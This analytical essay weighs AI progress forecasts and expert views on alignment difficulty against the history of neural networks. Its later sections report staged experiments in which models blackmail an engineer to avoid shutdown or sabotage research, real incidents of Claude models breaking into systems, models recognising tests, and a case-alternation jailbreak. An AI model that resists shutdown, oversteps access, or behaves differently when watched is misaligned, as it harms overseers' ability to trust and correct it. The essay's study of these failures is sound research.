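At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, repeated an earlier forecast that human-level AI would most likely arrive in 2025, with 2028 as the average of his distribution. He based it largely on the growth of computing power. He also expected that within eight years there would be an impressive early version that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nothing quite like that existed by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption pictures, chat, play video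 games and stack blocks with a robot arm, came in 2022. Legg's most likely year has passed, but 2028 is still ahead. This was an impressive forecast to make nine months before AlexNet, and far better than most of his colleagues would have made. But he could not have predicted from the growth of computing power that the most general systems would come from learning to predict text.

METR's time horizons are more direct, because they track what AI systems can do instead of what computers cost. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving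 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest 50% time horizon of a public model at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by only a little over four months.

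Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the earlier progress may just reflect how little difficulty increased within that range. However, the horizon has grown faster since models passed 30 minutes.

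Extending even a good trend requires choices. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November METR's figure was 27 hours. The new tasks differ from the ones she was forecasting, so the comparison is loose, but her original forecast looks better than her correction. She had reacted to the March measurement, which was very noisy, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours.

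Trends can also change without warning. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code, using a measure of error called log-perplexity. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster in January could not have foreseen this change from the previous four years of steady data. Slowdowns are no easier to predict. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post from earlier in 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027. As of November, the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still roughly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun.

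### The disagreement at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute defines its milestone precisely. It asks when more than half of its panelists will agree that a commercially available AI system meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
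- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. News reports usually omit the condition that it happens this century. With the 20% chance that it doesn't included, the panel's forecasts imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

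Other forecasters expect something comparable much sooner. In November, Patel (2026) explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind, having thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later, he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an estimate that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave on Patel's podcast.

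| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the institute's panel | The two conditions above, by agreement of most panelists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | The same | More than 50% before 2029 |
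| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

The differences between the milestones don't explain the gap. Patel's requires more skill, but the institute's requires a product that people can buy, a limit on cost, success in every desk job, and a majority of panelists willing to admit that it has happened. These conditions could add years, but they would hardly add twenty.

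Each lesson from the neural network episode does something different to the panel's date of 2050:

If experts underestimate how fast AI will progress, the mathematical olympiad gives a rough idea of how much to correct their forecasts. In 2022 the typical specialist thought AI was about eight years from a gold medal, and it took three. Applying the same ratio to the 24 years between 2026 and 2050 gives nine years, or 2035, but this estimate relies heavily on a single contest.

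If experts err in both directions, the forecast date of 2050 should stay the same, but the spread around it should widen. The chance of arrival within four years is about 2% if the waiting time follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the panel's dates of 2039 and 2050. Doubling the spread raises that chance to about 13%. For anyone who has to prepare for early arrival, a wider spread therefore has much the same practical effect as an earlier date.

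If trends are the best guide, the 27-hour time horizon METR measured would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, after a little more than six doublings. That would happen in the autumn of 2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2030 at the slower long-run rate.

These last dates are for software tasks with checkable answers, so how well they apply to real work depends on how closely it resembles those tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with OpenAI and Google's published figures on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed the same, it would push the dates back by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case the delay would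 grow too.

METR's November results show a similar weakness. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Patel thinks AI can accelerate its own development without much of this kind of judgment. He argues that solving a well-defined problem gives mathematicians only part of what they need, because they mainly want understanding, while AI companies mainly want whatever makes training work better, which they can measure. He gives the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of progress that came later than it had to. Researchers published it in 2017, but a friend of his at an AI company thinks they could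 have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

Erdil doubts that better software alone can produce the kind of intelligence explosion Patel expects. AI researchers would have to keep finding large improvements with a roughly fixed supply of computers and real-world data, and each round of improvement would have to make the next one possible. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years.

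The years before 2012 provide evidence for both sides. AlexNet supports Erdil because it depended on hardware and data that weren't available earlier, while speech recognition supports Patel because discouragement delayed it more than a lack of hardware or data did. Thousands of tireless AI researchers would surely have tried a deep network on speech years earlier, but they could not have collected ImageNet through reasoning alone.

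### Will more scale be enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas.

A large majority of experts now doubts that a method will reach a distant goal, and a minority replies that the method only needs more computing power and data. This is the closest modern equivalent of the old verdict on neural networks, and the comparison is tempting because the minority was right about neural networks.

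Results since then have mostly supported the minority view. The olympiad gold medal came four months after the survey, and the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem followed about a year later. METR's 50% time horizon rose from around an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. These results make it hard to argue that current approaches were close to their limit.

But none of this shows that the 76% were wrong, because the survey question doesn't define a current approach. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks, which was already in use in early 2025 but on a much smaller scale. The faster fall in OpenAI's prediction error is also ambiguous. Under the usual scaling laws, each equal improvement takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last, so progress from more computing alone should slow down. A sevenfold acceleration suggests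 that OpenAI also found better methods, which could count either as the new ideas skeptics thought the field needed or as ordinary refinements of the same approach.

Dismissals of neural networks in 1998 were just as vague. The institute's question is much less vague, even though its answer depends on a vote.

### Two differences from 1998

The comparison with today is strongest on scale. Someone who has watched AI fail at month-long projects has learned little about how systems with ten times the training would perform, just as researchers learned little from early tests on digits about how neural networks would perform on ImageNet. Measuring how quickly failures become rarer as models grow would help here too.

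The comparison is also weaker because neural networks are now the favorite. Machine-learning researchers in 1998 underrated an unpopular method, but they also overrated a popular one, the SVM, which many expected to keep performing best as problems grew. Anyone who expects neural networks to reach human level within a few years is assuming that they won't run into an unexpected limit as SVMs did. Someone who thinks experts overrate whatever is in fashion could therefore use the same history to argue for later dates.

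Financial interests also make expert opinion harder to interpret. A professor who preferred SVMs had a reputation to protect, while many of today's best-informed experts hold shares in companies whose value depends on rapid progress. Anthropic recently sold its shares to the public for the first time. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff. In the survey, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

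Financial interest is only one possible reason for the gap. Staff use stronger tools more often, and 59% of them said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans who use AI at work. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do, so they differ mainly about how fast it will improve, and experience and self-interest are hardest to separate on that question. A person's employer also doesn't determine their opinion. Erdil, who works for Google DeepMind, forecasts a later date than Patel, who makes podcasts. Academics have their own motive to doubt that scale is enough, because few universities can afford to compete on it.

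The best check on experts with a stake in the outcome is evidence that others can examine, and outsiders are worse off in this respect than they were in 2012. Vision researchers could check AlexNet's result themselves. Patel relies partly on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. METR's researchers reached that conclusion after three months inside the company. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

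## What the episode implies for expert views on alignment difficulty

In 2030, people will be able to score a forecast that AI will pass some milestone by then. Opinions on alignment difficulty are harder to score, partly because people mean very different things by "hard". Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has drawn a scale of how difficult alignment could be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with three steps in between: the steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error; the Apollo program, which took an enormous planned effort; and P versus NP, a problem about the limits of computing that has resisted half a century of work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

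Optimists and pessimists about alignment both cite the history of neural networks. Others reply that it is the wrong history to learn from.

### Three arguments about alignment

Some people who worry about alignment compare their position to Hinton's. As they tell it, the few researchers who knew neural networks best saw promise that the majority missed, and the majority was confident despite having little direct experience with them. Today many of the people who have worked longest on alignment are very worried, while most AI researchers have never studied it. The majority's calm is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small.

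The success of the minority who believed in neural networks doesn't show that the experts most worried about alignment are right, since most unpopular minorities are wrong. People who think a problem is grave are also more likely to spend a career on it, so their worry may have come before their expertise. The chance that a minority is right is a much better argument for working on its ideas than for accepting them, as it was with neural networks. Even a 5% chance of a catastrophe would be a good reason to fund work on alignment.

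Theorists gave reasons why large neural networks should overfit, but the networks worked anyway. Optimists about alignment argue that pessimism about it may also prove wrong, since much of it is theoretical too.

The closest parallel is an argument that counts possibilities. Suppose an AI system can meet 20 kinds of situation, can behave well or badly in each, and is trained on only ten. Of the 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of behavior that are good in all ten training situations, only one is also good in the other ten. If training picked one of these patterns at random, the chance of getting a system that behaves well in all 20 situations would be less than 0.1%.

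Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay that the same counting argument would prove that neural networks can't generalize at all. Far more functions fit the training photographs but fail on new ones than succeed on both. Networks generalize anyway because training doesn't pick among these functions at random.

That is a good reply to the counting argument, but it leaves open which patterns training favors. "Do what the developers intend" and "do whatever looks good to the grader" may both be simple rules, and they produce the same behavior wherever the grader can see what is happening. A network that learned the second rule would generalize very well and still be misaligned. The failure of the old theory is a reason to distrust confident proofs of doom, but it isn't evidence that training finds the intended rule.

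Critics of both arguments say the case doesn't apply to alignment. ImageNet was a public test that vision researchers already trusted, and when a neural network beat their methods on it, they switched within a year or two, so their mistake only delayed progress. Alignment has no agreed test of this kind, and a bad enough failure might leave nobody able to switch methods. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, described this as the need to succeed on the "first critical try".

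Alignment plainly lacks an agreed test, and experts also disagree about whether a mistake would be correctable. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with small failures giving warning of large ones, will think developers can learn from their mistakes as they did with steam engines. Someone who expects a system to hide its faults until it is too powerful to stop will not think so. The history of neural networks can't settle this disagreement, because nothing in it resembled a system hiding its faults.

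### The three pioneers disagree

If being right about neural networks gave someone authority on AI risk, the natural people to ask would be Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS News that humanity was like "somebody who has this really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they could be very sure the cub wouldn't want to kill them when it grew up. He put the risk of AI eventually taking control at 10 to 20%. Bengio told The Wall Street Journal that October that building machines that were far smarter than people and had self-preservation goals would be "like creating a competitor to humanity". He thought even a 1% chance of extinction was unacceptable.

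LeCun sees alignment as a design problem with a fairly clear solution. In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own longstanding proposal to "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they can pursue only the objectives people give them, within guardrails.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were all right about neural networks, so that success is no reason to trust one of them over the others. Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun, but three people are a tiny sample. The three are also partly talking about different systems. LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI and expects a different design to replace them, so his optimism is largely about systems that nobody has yet built at that level. Hinton and Bengio worry about the goals that systems trained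 roughly like today's might learn.

A better test of track records would use many forecasts by many people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test with its 2022 tournament, whose participants had answered both short-term questions and questions about extinction. It found no correlation between their accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about existential risk, so short-term accuracy doesn't yet show which side to trust.

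### What early alignment writers said about neural networks

Critics of alignment pessimism often point out that some of its founders underrated neural networks too. The main example is Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2007 blog post, he made fun of outsiders who always saw neural networks as the brilliant new idea that would overthrow the establishment. He wrote that the idea had been around for three decades and there was "Still no general intelligence."

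The next year he wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons". He thought a network trained by backpropagation resembled biology about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim", and that nobody should expect intelligence to emerge from a network just because the brain is also parallel and complicated.

Yudkowsky's defenders say his target was lazy reasoning. He made the remark about neurons in reply to a commenter who used the name Marvin Minsky and was defending the book *Perceptrons*. The post's main advice was to look at how a proposal works instead of which camp it belongs to, and in the same post he praised a robot that ran on a network of about 20 artificial neurons. His defenders add that the networks of 2007 could not have produced today's systems without faster computers and new designs.

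The robot is a weaker defense of Yudkowsky than it looks, because its builders had copied a biological circuit and knew what every neuron did. That fits his view at the time that general AI would have to come from a design its makers understood in depth. Today's leading systems were built without that understanding. One defender also suggests that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about the promise of neural networks because he thought them dangerous. But he could have said nothing about networks at all, or published a coded prediction to reveal later. Without a record of the forecast, he can't be given credit for it.

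Yudkowsky was wrong about which method would work because, like many machine-learning theorists, he wanted to understand a method before trusting it. His view of what would happen if neural networks did work has held up better. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he acknowledged that they had grown more powerful over decades of slow tweaking. He warned that they were opaque, that their inventors hadn't been thinking about long-term safety, and that the world might end up with mature, powerful techniques that could not be made safe without starting again. Nobody yet knows whether neural networks can be made safe without starting again, but their opacity is one of the main problems alignment researchers now work on.

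Other people who worried early about AI risk were more favorable to neural networks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI could well arrive in the first third of the 21st century, and he took seriously the possibility of reaching it with brain-like networks and enough hardware. Shane Legg, who made the impressive 2011 forecast, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in the same year. Since concern about alignment didn't depend on one opinion of neural networks, Yudkowsky's mistake about them is mainly evidence about his own judgment.

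### What experts think now

The largest survey of AI researchers on these questions dates from late 2023, before most of the progress of the past three years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues got answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Different groups of respondents answered different versions of the question about extinction:

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
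|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causes the first outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the danger easier to imagine. The answers show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but they are too unstable for the difference between 5% and 10% to count as knowledge.

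Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This worried group is far larger than the group that defended neural networks in 2000, which weakens the comparison between the two.

Of the researchers, 54% called alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Most still didn't think it more valuable to work on than other problems. They may have thought that useful work had to wait for more capable systems.

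Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many had formed their views without encountering the main arguments. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain resources. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. They resemble the vision researchers who dismissed neural networks without having trained one successfully. But people who find an argument convincing are also more likely to learn its vocabulary, so the pattern doesn't show that reading more would have changed the less worried experts' minds.

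Hubinger gave a much more specific opinion in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had just resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considered the risk from current models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*).

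Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will take a number like "more than 10%" from someone like Hubinger as an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The objection is correct, and Hubinger did call the number a personal opinion. But the experts of 1998 avoided numbers, so their confidence is now hard to judge. People can at least learn from Hubinger's number how worried Hubinger is.

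A forecast that gives extinction a 12% chance by 2036 will never be much evidence of whether the forecaster is well calibrated. If everyone survives, that is the outcome the forecaster thought likely, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to check the forecast.

Public remarks may not match private beliefs, either. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them privately. Coxon had left the industry in protest and was hardly neutral, but senior people do have an obvious reason to sound moderate. They may also have reasons to sound alarmed, because calling AI enormously dangerous implies that it is enormously powerful. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads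 of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown that month.

### Does good behavior carry over?

Experiments on current models can help more than any of these opinions, because optimists and pessimists expect different results. If good behavior learned in one setting usually carries over to very different ones, alignment looks more like the steam engine. If every new setting needs its own correction, developers will always be behind.

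Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They staged scenarios in which a model acts on its own and can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of cases. The researchers then gave it several kinds of extra training. The amounts below are in tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process.

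| Extra training | Amount | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

The result in the last row is the surprising one. In that training, the model only advised people who faced temptations or took actions, and never did either itself. This training worked about as well as the best training on near copies of the test, but used one twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better on a broader set of automated checks for misbehavior.

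The reasons given in the advice seem to have mattered most. Each answer went through a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants the model to have. Without that step, the rate of wrong actions was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

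Neither side's simplest theory predicts all of these results. Thousands of examples of resisting temptation barely helped, which is evidence against the optimistic view that models copy good examples. The advice had broader effects than pessimists would expect if every correction stayed narrow.

The cause of the original blackmail is also unclear. One model reasoned that it had to act because being shut down would stop it from serving its goal, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But Kutasov and colleagues think the models mostly treated the scene as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in fiction, because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The models behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, better training data can fix much of the problem, although an AI that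 blackmails people because it is imitating fiction is still dangerous.

Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. "Often" is too vague to compare with the percentages above, but the interpretability team helps investigate misbehavior in released models, so it sees failures that a planned experiment might miss.

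Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of narrow success. Anthropic trained it on staged temptations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes the danger as a landscape with peaks of good behavior in the situations that training covered and troughs in between. For example, ChatGPT for a while refused to explain how to make methamphetamine when asked normally, but explained it when the user alternated capital and small letters.

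These troughs matter outside the laboratory. Although Anthropic had used the new methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, in July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behavior.

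Alignment training therefore carries over sometimes, and researchers are learning what helps, but developers can't yet rely on it. Hubinger co-authored the Kutasov paper, which was some of the best news in the field, yet four months later he still put the probability of extinction above 10%. His estimate is compatible with the paper's results because he is worried about systems that people can no longer supervise. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* objects that today's systems already provide evidence about the difficult parts, since they became intelligent without turning into ruthless optimizers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* takes a position between these. It reports that the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, but his range for existential risk still starts at 5%.

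### What could play the part of ImageNet?

ImageNet changed minds because skeptics such as Malik had accepted that kind of test before they knew the result. An equivalent for alignment would need both sides to agree in advance on a test, a score and what each would conclude from it. The test would have to use situations unlike those in training and be impossible for developers to train on.

Scores on known alignment tests are already easy to raise. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without human direction on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and violations of privacy. It found training methods that improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. This is useful work, but Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". A commenter on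 *broadening the training set for alignment* thinks "the whole hard part" is finding a fair set of held-out tests.

Even a secret test can miss a difference in values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, but they could still score the same on a test that closely resembled the shared training.

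The number of cases is another difficulty. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, there is 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. This would be tolerable for misread checks but not for attempts to escape human control.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. For image recognition this was a fair assumption, since a network has no way to tell a contest photograph from any other and no reason to treat it differently. Language models can often tell. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found signs of this even when the model didn't mention it. Their method works in three steps:

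1. Record the numbers inside the model at some point while it is processing text.
2. Have a copy of the model describe those numbers in ordinary words.
3. Have another copy reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, and train both copies to make the reconstruction closer.

A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain some of the original information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one, and other methods supported this finding. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so any single description could mislead.

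As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that a test for such goals never raises a false alarm. If the test would expose the goal half the time, passing it lowers the chance to 11%. If the model usually recognizes the test, so that the goal would be exposed only 5% of the time, passing lowers the chance to just over 19%. Failing would be conclusive in both cases, so a benchmark of this kind could settle the argument in the pessimists' favor much more easily than in the optimists'.

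A partial way around this is to test the auditors instead. Researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and ask others to find it, so the researchers know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that automated auditors did better on such a benchmark when they could use the descriptions. Success would show that auditors can find planted faults, but faults that arise by accident in a more capable model may be harder to spot.

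Auditors also have less written reasoning to read than they used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As models write down less of their reasoning, a good score will depend more on tools that read their internal numbers, and those tools are still new.
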